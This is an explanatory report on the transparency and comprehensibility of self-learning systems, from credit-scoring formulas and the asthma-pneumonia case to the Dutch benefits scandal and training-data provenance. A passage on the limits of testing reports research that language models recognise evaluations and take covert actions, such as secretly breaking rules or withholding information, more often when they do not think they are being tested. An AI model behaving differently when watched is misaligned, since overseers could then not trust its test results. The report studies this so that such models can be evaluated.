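# Transparency and comprehensibility of self-learning systems: what engineers and users need to understand

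## What is a self-learning system, and why is it hard to understand?

A self-learning system is a computer system that gets its behaviour from data. Engineers choose a type of formula and a set of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in the formula until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes the resulting rule by hand. Lenders use such systems to score loan applications. The large language models behind today's chatbots are also self-learning systems, but many orders of magnitude larger. Many people believe that humans must still understand how these systems work. How far they can depends on who they are and whether they want to understand the origin of the data, the processing steps, what the system stores, or the reason for a single output.

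### Written rules and learned rules

A bank's software might contain an instruction to flag every transaction above £10,000 for human review. Ostmann and Dorobantu (2021), in *AI in Financial Services*, use this as their example of a rule written by a programmer. Somebody chose that threshold, can presumably explain why, and can change it. To get a learned rule, the bank would instead collect past transactions, mark the fraudulent ones, and run a procedure that searches for a formula to separate them from the legitimate ones. This search is called training. The resulting formula, which turns an input into an output, is the model, and the numbers that training adjusts are its parameters, or weights.

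A small lending model, with invented numbers, shows the parts:

z = 1.0 − 1.0L + 0.2Y − 0.5E

L is the number of late payments in the past year, Y the age of the applicant's oldest account in years, and E the number of recent credit enquiries. The lender approves the loan if z is at least 1. An applicant with one late payment, a five-year-old account and two enquiries gets z = 1.0 − 1.0 + 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, so the lender refuses the loan. The score also converts into a probability of repayment, 1/(1+e^−z), which is 50 percent for this applicant and about 73 percent at the cut-off of z = 1.

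Real scoring models take more inputs than this, but the form is realistic. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) cites a 2011 technical report by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. According to the report, FICO trained its credit models with logistic regression, the method behind the formula above, partly because people can interpret the result. The inputs included late payments and the average age of accounts.

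Training starts from arbitrary parameters and corrects them in small steps, using past loans whose outcome the lender knows. A repaid loan counts as 1 and a default as 0. For each loan, the procedure computes the model's probability, subtracts it from the outcome to get an error, and shifts every parameter by a small step size times the error times the matching input. Suppose the parameters have the values above, and the next past borrower had the same record as the refused applicant but repaid the loan. The error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a step size of 0.01, the constant rises from 1.0 to 1.005, the weight on late payments from −1.0 to −0.995, the weight on account age from 0.2 to 0.225, and the weight on enquiries from −0.5 to −0.49. The same borrower would now get z = 0.155, a probability of 54 percent. Over thousands of corrections, some raise a parameter and others lower it, and the parameters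 settle where these changes roughly cancel out.

People chose the three inputs, the shape of the formula and the loans to learn from, and they wrote the rule that sets the cut-off at 1. But the system learned the half-point deduction for an enquiry from the loans, without anyone choosing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, make the same distinction for neural networks: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Most models stop learning at release, but some keep adjusting their parameters in operation.

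### What a person can read off a small model

Ostmann and Dorobantu list three things a person might want to know about a model's logic: which inputs it uses, how it turns them into an output, and under what conditions it would produce a particular output. They illustrate this with a credit score equal to 200 plus half the applicant's weekly income in pounds, so a score of 600 requires an income of £800 a week.

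We can answer all three questions just as directly from the lending formula. It uses three inputs. One late payment takes a point off the score, as much as five years of account history adds. Each one-point change multiplies or divides the odds of repayment by about 2.7. Anyone can check by hand that, with no late payment and everything else unchanged, the refused applicant would reach z = 1 and get the loan.

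Lipton calls this property simulatability, meaning that a person can take the inputs and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. He points out that it depends on a model's size as much as on its type. A linear formula with tens of thousands of inputs is no easier to follow than a neural network, and a compact network may be easier to follow than a deep decision tree. Researchers who want simulatable models therefore limit their size. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its decision trees.

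Even a short formula can mislead a careless reader, because the meaning of each weight depends on the other inputs. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may be associated with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, the half point per enquiry might shrink or vanish if the lender added income to the formula and retrained it. The formula correctly describes how the score is calculated, but not why people with many enquiries repay less often.

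### Why nobody can read a model with billions of parameters

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to continue text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In the first stage, the correct output is whatever comes next in the text, so the text itself provides the right answers. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts each score to a probability by dividing e raised to that score by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. With only two options, scored z and 0, this is the 1/(1+e^−z) of the lending model. The last step is therefore familiar, and the difficulty lies in how the model computes the scores.

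Self-learning systems are hard to understand partly because of their size. Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), it was the largest model with downloadable weights when its weights came out in July 2026. Anyone with about 1.4 terabytes of disk space can download the parameters and look at any of them, but reading them all at one per second would take close to 89,000 years. Stepping through the calculation for a single token, with one multiplication per active parameter and one second per multiplication, would take about 3,300 years.

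More time would not solve the problem, because the numbers lack the labels that make the lending formula readable. A neural network consists of units, called neurons, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Suppose the lender adds one such unit, h = max(0, L + E − 2), and gives it a weight of −0.8 in the score. For an applicant with no late payments, the first two enquiries leave h at zero. For an applicant with two late payments, every enquiry lowers the score by an extra 0.8. The effect of an enquiry now depends on the rest of the application, so no single number describes it. One such unit is still manageable, but a language model stacks vast numbers of them in layers, each layer working on the outputs of earlier ones.

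Individual neurons also respond to several unrelated concepts, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists among the field's fundamental challenges. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the idea with five concepts and two neurons.

If the two neurons are the axes of a plane, each of the five concepts is an arrow from the origin, with 72 degrees between neighbours. When one concept is present at full strength, each neighbouring concept also registers at about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees. This interference does little harm as long as the concepts seldom occur together. Most concepts are absent from most texts, so a network gains by representing more concepts than it has neurons. This makes the network harder to interpret, because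 a high value in the first neuron is compatible with more than one of the five concepts.

Researchers have made some progress on this. By mid-2024 they were extracting recognisable concepts from models with billions of parameters, so *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) is probably too bleak in describing the work so far as limited to toy models and small fragments of larger networks. Barez and colleagues, who report these results, also warn that many of the extracted concepts may play no causal part in the model's outputs. Neither account describes anyone reading a large model as one reads the lending formula.

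### Three sources of opacity

The refused applicant may fail to understand the decision for different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless for another. The sociologist Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) sets out the standard division of these reasons into secrecy, lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between how machine learning optimises in many dimensions and how people reason.

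Secrecy means that the lender has the formula but will not show it. The motive is often commercial, and a supplier's contract may treat the code as a trade secret even towards the bank that uses it. Lenders may also fear that applicants will game the score. This fear has some basis, since Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, without becoming any more able to repay. The remedy is disclosure, though not necessarily to everyone. PyKale's *Machine learning transparency*, from an open course on machine learning, gives the example of fraud detection, where a good reason to keep the system's logic from customers need not be a reason to keep it from a regulator.

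If the lender publishes the formula but the applicant last saw algebra at school, the obstacle is a lack of technical skill, which further disclosure doesn't fix. Burrell's remedy is education. Someone who already has the skill can also explain the decision, and this seems better for a single refusal, because hearing "you were refused because of the late payment" takes a few seconds, while a course in statistics takes months.

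The mismatch remains even when the model is public and the reader is an expert. Ostmann and Dorobantu call this inscrutability and consider such models opaque to everyone. It stems from what the model learns as well as from its size. A flexible model may learn that, under certain conditions, a higher income goes with a higher risk of default. It may also give weight to a customer's switch from an expensive supermarket to a discount chain, which could indicate either thrift or financial trouble. Even when such a pattern is real, a loan officer may not be able to use it in their reasoning.

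Disclosure and education do not solve this problem. It helps to replace the complex model with one simple enough for a person to follow, or to use a separate method that approximately explains the complex model. Burrell also considers keeping machine learning out of some critical uses. The separate methods are the weakest of these remedies because, as Ostmann and Dorobantu caution, they cannot fully replace what a person learns by reading an interpretable model directly.

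Addressing one source of opacity can do little for the others, as Kimi K3 shows. Moonshot published the model's weights, which removed most of the secrecy around the finished model but left the mismatch unchanged.

### Transparency and comprehensibility

Much of the confusion in debates about AI comes from treating transparency and comprehensibility as the same property. Transparency means that information about a system is available to those who need it. Ostmann and Dorobantu define it in much the same way, as does the FCA, the British financial regulator that commissioned their report. Comprehensibility means that a given person can use the information to understand, predict or challenge what the system does. Not everyone separates the terms this way. Lipton calls a model transparent when people can understand how it works, which makes comprehensibility part of transparency.

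A system can easily be transparent without being comprehensible. Information that is useful to one person can be useless to another. Ethics of AI's *What is transparency?*, a chapter of an online course, discusses proposals that public authorities should publish the code behind their automated decisions, but expresses doubt that this would help, since most people cannot read code. Its sample of some thirty lines sorts a population, draws 2,000 people at random and marks them as an experimental group. A lay reader would learn nothing from the code, but nearly everything from the sentence "A lottery picked 2,000 people." An auditor who wants to repeat the draw would also need its starting number, which the program takes from the computer's clock.

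Information about a system can also concern either its logic or the process behind it. Information about the logic covers the model's inputs and how they lead to an output. Information about the process covers the system's design, training, testing and use, including where the data came from, who checked it, how well the model performed and who set the cut-off. The lending formula gives the complete logic but doesn't show whether the half point per enquiry is based on forty past loans or forty thousand. Kimi K3 has a similar gap on a larger scale. Its parameters are public, but Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reports that Moonshot has not released the complete training data or every part of the training process.

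### Engineers, users and affected people

The information a person needs depends on their role. An engineer builds, trains or maintains the system. A user works with its outputs, as a loan officer or a doctor does. An affected person is someone the system produces an output about, such as a loan applicant. Ostmann and Dorobantu instead distinguish people inside the firm from people outside it, which groups engineers with loan officers. That distinction is too coarse for questions of understanding, because a loan officer may know no more about the formula than the applicant does.

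The three also need to know different things. An engineer at the lender wants to know why the weight on enquiries changed after the last round of training, and for which borrowers the model is least accurate. The loan officer needs to know which inputs the score already includes. PyKale's *System transparency* explains that a person who does not know this may count the same factor twice, for example by marking down an applicant for a late payment that has already lowered the score by a full point. The applicant wants to know what would change the answer, such as whether a 3 percent pay rise would help. One person can also have two of these roles. Someone who asks a language model about their own symptoms is both its user and the person affected by its answer.

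This report refers to two European laws where these roles matter legally. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, has been in force since 2018 and gives people rights over the use of their personal data, including in automated decisions about them. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies in stages and puts duties mainly on those who develop and deploy AI systems. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, its duties for providers of general-purpose models have been in force since 2 August 2025.

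## Why should people have to understand how it reaches its outputs?

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission to propose laws on robots and AI, makes an unusually strong demand for understanding. Paragraph 12 says that it should always be possible to give the rationale for any AI-assisted decision that can substantially affect someone's life, and that it must always be possible to reduce the system's computations "to a form comprehensible by humans". It also says that advanced robots should carry a "black box" that records every transaction, including the logic that contributed to the machine's decisions. The term here refers to a recorder like the one in an aircraft, although in discussions of AI it usually means a system whose workings nobody can read.

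The resolution was a non-binding recommendation, but it is a useful standard because it allows no exceptions. The small lending model meets it easily because anyone can follow its calculation by hand and see the reasons for a refusal.

A large language model could also have a recorder, but this would make the logic available without making it comprehensible. Any summary short enough to read leaves out nearly all of the calculation, and paragraph 12 sets no limit on how much it may leave out. One vague sentence is enough if a summary may omit anything, but no large model can comply if omissions are forbidden.

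How much an explanation of the system can leave out depends on what people need it for. They may want to find errors, contest decisions, assign responsibility or keep control of the system. Each purpose requires different knowledge, and often different people need it.

### Finding errors

A model can do well on every test and still be dangerous, because it may have learned a pattern that is real in the training data but stops holding once people act on the model's outputs. Tests that use data from the same source won't reveal this, because those data contain the same pattern. Someone who knows the field could spot the problem, but only if they can see what the model has learned.

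The best-known example is an American research project from the mid-1990s that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project rejected its most accurate models, which were neural networks. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the networks assigned the higher risk to the first in 86 percent of pairs on one dataset, compared with 77 percent for logistic regression.

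A less accurate model, made of readable if-then rules, contained the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked the doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics notice breathing problems early and seek help sooner. Hospitals usually admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care, and this care worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

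Testing would not reveal the danger. Suppose 20 percent of asthmatics with pneumonia would die if sent home and 5 percent would die with intensive care, while 11 percent of other pneumonia patients die. Every asthmatic in the data received intensive care, so the model predicts a 5 percent risk for asthmatics, which matches the test data. If a hospital sends them home because their predicted risk is lower than that of other patients, their actual risk rises to 20 percent.

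The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but an engineer could correct this by changing one weight. The team could also have repaired the neural networks, for example by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk.

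This caution looks justified in hindsight. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. The asthma effect reappeared, and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, probably for the same reason. The rule-based model had no rule about chest pain. The team never confirmed that the neural networks had learned these patterns, but this is a reasonable inference because the networks fitted the same data more closely.

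On these data, the readable model was also slightly more accurate than the less readable methods it was compared with. This supports computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's case for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions.

To find such errors, engineers need to see the general patterns a model has learned and show them to people who know the field. Both groups also need to know what the model is for. The asthma effect is dangerous in a hospital's model, but Caruana points out that an insurer estimating future costs would want to keep it because it makes the predictions more accurate.

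### Contesting decisions

People can challenge the grounds for a decision only if they know what those grounds are. A refused loan applicant may be the only person who knows that the late payment on her record never happened. This doesn't help her unless she learns that late payments affected the decision and someone at the bank has the authority to correct it. The argument for explaining decisions to the people they affect therefore assumes that some decisions rest on false information or unacceptable grounds, that those people can help identify these problems, and that an objection can change the result.

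The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what happens when people lack this information. About 583,000 households received childcare benefit at the time of an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Between 2013 and 2019, the tax authority's benefits office used a self-learning model to help choose which applications to check.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a system that scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate. The office supplied the indicators, and the model gave them weights that varied over time. Officials then reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand, but the system did not show them why a score was high, so they could not have explained it to the families.

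One of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (DutchNews, 2021) reports Amnesty's finding that people without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores as a result. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had already concluded in July 2020 that this use of nationality was discriminatory. It was also unnecessary, because the office had less intrusive options, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. In December 2021 the authority imposed fines totalling €2.75 million for the indicator, which the office had used from at least March 2016 to October 2018, and for keeping data on Dutch citizens' second nationalities.

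In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which eventually brought down the government, the model selected applications for review, and officials falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a set of questions and answers about its investigation, calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. That description seems more accurate than the one in Amnesty's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), which covers the same investigation but presents the false accusations as a result of the system.

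A parent who learned that her nationality had raised her score could have objected to that directly. Another indicator, the age of the applicant's citizen service number, would have been much harder to challenge. It sounds neutral, but an adult with a recently issued number has probably moved to the country recently. At parliament's request, the government published the model and explained how it worked, which prompted further studies. An analysis in April 2022 found that the service number indicator also had a discriminatory effect, according to a December 2024 report published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the Dutch senate.

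For that analysis, which the government sent to the Tweede Kamer, officials looked at who had actually been manually reviewed after the model selected them between 2014 and 2019. No family could have done this analysis with only its own file. Affected people need the main reasons for their own result, but regulators and researchers need data on everyone the system scored. European law now gives people some rights to an explanation of their own case.

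### Assigning responsibility

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines undermine the usual way of deciding who is responsible when a machine causes harm. We can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, and to have control they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that specifies its behaviour, so control passes from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator is then responsible for the consequences if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

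Matthias imagines a lift system that keeps learning from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The operator gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the failure because the system had changed its own parameters since installation. Such a system learns by trial and error, so it will sometimes make mistakes even if its engineers did everything right. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, where nobody has enough control to be justly blamed.

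The gap is narrower in practice. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without adequate warnings. People who cannot predict a system's individual outputs can still decide whether and where to use it, and with what safeguards. A lender whose model stops learning at release can test the exact formula it will use. And the Dutch regulator did not need to trace how the model weighed nationality in each case, because using nationality at all was a human choice. The gap remains only where harm comes from a pattern that nobody chose and that no reasonable check would have found.

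Better understanding can reduce this remainder, but only if it comes early enough. An engineer who discovers the asthma rule after patients have died can explain the deaths, but nobody had that knowledge when it could have prevented them. The people who approve a system therefore need to understand its likely failures before it goes into use, and investigators later need records of what those people knew and checked. In the Dutch case, the benefits office adopted a data protection assessment of its model only in March 2021, years after it started using the model.

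The European Parliament raised the same concern in its resolution, warning that existing liability law would not be sufficient for robots whose learning makes their behaviour partly unpredictable. The recorder it proposed would help investigators reconstruct events, but they could not determine from a recording alone who should have acted differently.

### Keeping control

The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that being able to switch a machine off is of little use if "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly but the patient cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he finds out six months too late that he should have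 stopped production.

Wiener argued that people's understanding of a machine must keep pace with its performance, because machines can act faster than people can work out what the machines are doing, and some of the consequences are irreversible. He accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but this could take years or generations. He already had learning systems in mind, including programs that could beat their own programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training.

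This argument is stronger for some systems than for others. A lender can delay a single loan decision by a day without much harm, and can reconsider a refusal. But a faulty lending model can refuse thousands of people before anyone notices, so the lender needs to monitor the pattern of refusals as well as individual cases.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, warned that people come to depend on systems no one fully understands. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) observed that teams often spend years building large systems, and that most of the original programmers have left by the time anyone uses them. No single person or small team then understands the whole system. Any substantial change is likely to break it, but too many people rely on it to abandon it. His examples included hand-programmed military systems and operating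 systems, so the problem can arise without machine learning. Machine learning makes it worse, because a learned rule may never have had an author who understood it.

Weizenbaum (1976) wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that people who rely on autonomous machines must explain to themselves what the machines do "and even how they do what they do", or else their reliance comes from despair or blind faith. This asks too much if it applies to everyone. Airline passengers don't need to understand aerodynamics, because they can reasonably trust the engineers, inspectors and pilots who do.

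To keep control of a self-learning system, the people who can intervene must understand it, though they don't need to follow every calculation. Operators need to know what the system is currently doing, which signs indicate trouble, and what will happen if they stop it. Engineers need to know how to change it without causing new failures.

### The case for trusting results

Several philosophers think the demand for understanding goes too far, especially in medicine. Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it relieves pain. Lithium stabilises many patients' moods, though its mechanism remains uncertain. Doctors use such treatments because careful studies show they work.

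London also argues that explanations can mislead. Medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, and doctors who trusted plausible theories have given patients useless or harmful treatments. On this view, good evidence that something works should count for more than a convincing explanation of why. Insisting on a readable model can also lead to deaths. If an opaque model detects 95 of 100 cancers and a readable one detects 90, choosing the readable one means that five more patients have their cancer missed.

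Another objection is that machines should not be held to a higher standard than people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that people are often poor at identifying the real causes of their own decisions. Yet when a judge gives reasons for a sentence, we accept an account of what the judge believed and wanted to achieve, without asking for a description of the judge's neurons. Zerilli and colleagues argue that explanations of automated decisions should be of the same kind, and that asking for the machine's inner workings sets an unrealistically high standard.

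Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a general account of when people can justifiably trust a system that isn't transparent. Under this account, which they call computational reliabilism, a person can believe a system's result if the system usually produces correct results. To establish that it does, engineers can verify and validate the system, check that its results stay stable when conditions vary, and look at its record of success and failure, and experts in the field can assess its methods and results. Durán and Jongsma also question whether explanations can replace this evidence, because if a second program explains the first, people need a reason to trust the second program as well.

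Together, these objections show that trusting a system does not always require understanding its inner workings, and that a readable model with poor results deserves less trust than an opaque one with excellent results.

### What testing can miss

The comparison with drugs is limited because a drug trial tests an action. Researchers give aspirin to some patients and a placebo to others, then compare the outcomes. The pneumonia researchers tested only predictions, using patients whom hospitals had already treated in the usual way. Their results showed that the neural networks could predict deaths under existing care, but gave little evidence of what would happen if hospitals changed that care in response to the predictions.

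A proper trial of the networks could have revealed the asthma problem, so the case does not refute London's standard of evidence. But some asthmatics might have died at home before the researchers noticed. The researchers instead found the problem by reading one rule, without putting any patient at risk. Even if trials are the final test of whether a system works, understanding helps people decide which systems are safe enough to try.

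Validation also covers only the conditions tested. A lending model that performed well during an economic boom may fail in a recession. A diagnostic model may perform worse at a hospital with different scanners. Engineers can reduce this risk with more varied tests, but they first have to think of the relevant conditions. Knowing what the model relies on helps them identify these conditions.

Large language models create a further difficulty because they can sometimes distinguish a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and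 the human comparison group reached 92 percent.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test, which the previous result alone does not show. The researchers studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding relevant information. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less frequent and that a lack of it made them more frequent. A model may therefore look safer in a test than it would be in use.

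Passing a test is evidence of reliability only if the system behaves in the test much as it will behave later. The lending formula meets this condition for identical inputs, because it always gives them the same score. A language model responds to the whole context, including any signs that it is in a test, so it may behave differently later. More tests of the same kind don't fix this. Researchers can make tests more realistic, or they can examine the model's reasoning and internal calculations, which requires understanding how the model works.

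On the double-standard objection, Zerilli and colleagues are right that a loan applicant does not need a list of parameters. But their standard still requires reasons that an affected person can understand, and the Dutch families did not receive even those. There are also good reasons to examine machines more closely than people in some respects. A flawed model can affect every application in the country, many more than one prejudiced official handles. Engineers can also rerun a model with a single input changed, which nobody can do with a judge.

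Reliability also leaves questions about fairness and responsibility open. A fraud model might be right about most of the families it flags and still use nationality unlawfully. Durán and Jongsma accept a version of this point, holding that a reliable result gives a doctor good reason to believe it but does not by itself justify acting on it. Matthias goes further and dismisses statistical reliability as an answer to the responsibility question, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts perform well does not rule out an error in the next one. This seems too quick, since we can hold a drug company responsible for releasing a medicine with a known rate of serious side effects even though nobody can predict which patients will suffer them. We can use reliability figures to judge whether someone took an acceptable risk, but not to explain to a particular patient or applicant why the system failed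 them.

### Why disclosure is not enough

People who want more scrutiny of a system may expect too much from publishing information about it. Transparency may not make a system comprehensible, and Ananny and Crawford (2018) point out in *Seeing without knowing* that even people who understand a system may lack the power to change it. An organisation can publish so much material that the important parts are hard to find. Disclosure can also shift supervision to members of the public who lack the time, skill or authority for it. Some systems change so quickly that a published description soon becomes outdated.

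Ananny and Crawford also object to treating the algorithm as the whole system, because its effects depend on the people and institutions around it. In the Netherlands, a perfect description of the risk model would not have explained how officials treated the families the model selected.

The Dutch case supports their argument, although it also shows that disclosure can help. Publishing the model led to new analyses, one of which exposed the problem with the age of citizen service numbers. But this happened because parliament could demand the information and analysts could examine the outcomes, just as the earlier fines depended on a regulator with the power to impose them. The finding came in April 2022, more than two years after the end of the period the analysts examined.

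## What can be known about where the training data came from?

Data provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it, on what terms, and what they changed. A lender can keep a fairly complete record for its past loans. For a large language model, much of this information never reaches the developers, who keep a good part of the rest secret.

### What the record has to contain

Suppose the lender trains its model on 40,000 past loans. A full record would include where the data came from, who collected them and when, and what consent or licence covers them. It would also cover how the loans were chosen, who labelled each one as repaid or defaulted and by what rule, and every later change to the data. A gap in any of these can hide an error that testing misses.

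Selection is probably the most misleading part, because the lender knows the outcome only for loans it made. Suppose 1,000 past applicants had four or more recent enquiries, and 600 of them would have repaid. Managers interviewed them all and approved the 100 who impressed them most, of whom 90 repaid. The training data then show a 90 percent repayment rate for people with many enquiries, so the model learns that enquiries are nearly harmless. If the lender drops the interviews and approves everyone in this group, 40 percent will default. An engineer could predict this from knowing about the interviews, but not from the table of loans alone.

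If the data's source isn't recorded, engineers may merge files from two credit bureaus that count enquiries differently. One may count only enquiries from lenders, while the other also counts people checking their own file, and the lending formula would subtract half a point for each check. A collector can also have a motive to distort the data, such as a broker on commission who leaves out late payments. Without dates, nobody can tell whether all the loans come from years of very low interest rates.

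Labels are inconsistent when one office marks a loan as a default after 90 days without payment and another waits until it writes the loan off. Changes made to the data later can do as much harm. If someone filled in every missing account age with a zero, an applicant whose eight-year-old account is missing from the file loses 1.6 points, more than for a late payment. A missing licence has no effect on accuracy, so accuracy tests won't reveal it. The lender finds out when a rights holder objects to the use of the data, and may then have to withdraw the model.

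### Datasheets and provenance graphs

Computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet. They took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply detailed information with each component. The Virginia General Assembly's *AI Training Data Brief* lists the seven stages a datasheet covers: motivation, composition, collection, preparation (including cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. The brief also describes data statements, a related format for language data, which include the variety of language in the texts and the background of the people who labelled them.

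A datasheet is for people to read. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a format that programs can also follow. It has three building blocks. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a model. An activity is something that uses or produces entities, such as merging two files. An agent is a person, organisation or program that is responsible for an activity. Standard links between them record which entities an activity used, which it produced, which agent was responsible, and which earlier entity each new one derives from.

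In the lender's case, a bureau's file of enquiries and the bank's file of loan outcomes are entities. An engineer (the agent) runs a merge (the activity) that produces a training table. Training is another activity, which uses the table to produce the model. If the bureau admits in June that its March file counted some enquiries twice, the lender can follow the links forward from that file to every table and model that depends on it. An auditor can follow them backwards from the model. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) call such structures provenance graphs in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications on language models and their data.

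A PROV graph would show that a table of 100 loans came from a list of 1,000 applicants, and a datasheet could record that managers chose those 100 after interviews. Someone has to fill in both, and neither format provides a way to check whether an entry is true.

People often don't know where a model's training data came from. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, in which only 44.2 percent of models had a page describing them. This may be partly because of how documentation tools are designed. *From Reflection to Repair* (2026), a review of 59 academic works on dataset documentation, found that the creators of these tools tend to make them too general and to start from their own needs.

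### How the record gets lost

Most text for language models comes from crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and save what they find. A crawler can log each page's address and the time of its visit, but it cannot determine who wrote the text, whether the site had the right to publish it, or whether the author would agree to this use. A novel on a pirate site, for example, enters the collection under that site's address. The collections are too large to check by hand. FineWeb, a public dataset of filtered web text, contains up to 15 trillion tokens, according to Hohensinner and colleagues. They add that sources can change and that earlier versions may become inaccessible, so even a correct address may lead an auditor to a different text.

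Developers often use smaller datasets to train a model for particular tasks. People copy and combine these datasets and upload the result under a new name, without the original licence terms. MIT's *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* (2024) reports on an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets from popular hosting sites by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers from MIT and elsewhere. More than 70 percent of the datasets lacked some licence information, and about 50 percent had information that contained errors. The team went back to the original sources and reduced the share of datasets without a specified licence to around 30 percent. So in many cases the information existed, but whoever repackaged the data had not passed it on. The correct licences were often stricter than the ones listed on the hosting sites.

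The Initiative later audited nearly 4,000 datasets of text, speech and video. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences of their own, yet over 80 percent of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that restrict commercial use. An engineer who reads only the dataset's own licence would conclude that most of this material is free to use. Besides causing legal problems, a wrong description can lead engineers to train a model on data unsuited to its task, according to MIT's report.

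Synthetic data, meaning training examples that another model has written, are harder to trace to their original sources. The engineer can record which model wrote an example and in response to what instruction. But the content ultimately derives from the first model's training data, which its developer may not have disclosed. Hohensinner and colleagues describe this as a second layer of unknown sources, and warn that biases and proprietary material can pass from the first model to the second. Nobody can recover the missing sources by inspecting the finished model, because its parameters contain no links back to the training texts.

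### What developers must disclose

Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The duty also applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, 2026).

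The legal news site Mondaq lists the law's twelve categories. Five concern origin and rights: the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information. Developers must also give the number of data points, their types, and how the datasets serve the system's purpose. The other four are the period of collection, the date of first use, any cleaning or modification, and the use of synthetic data. These categories cover most of what a provenance record needs, but they leave a large gap because none directly covers how the developer decided what to include and what to leave out.

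In practice the answers are very general. OpenAI and Anthropic both responded to every category, but neither named any datasets. OpenAI's summary mentions "data that may be protected by copyright" alongside data in the public domain. Almost any large collection of text contains both, so a novelist can't learn from the summary whether her books were used.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They do this using a three-part template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". In the first part, providers identify themselves and the model and give the broad types of data. In the second, they list their sources: public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, user data,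 synthetic data and other sources. In the third, they describe how they respected restrictions on text and data mining and removed illegal content.

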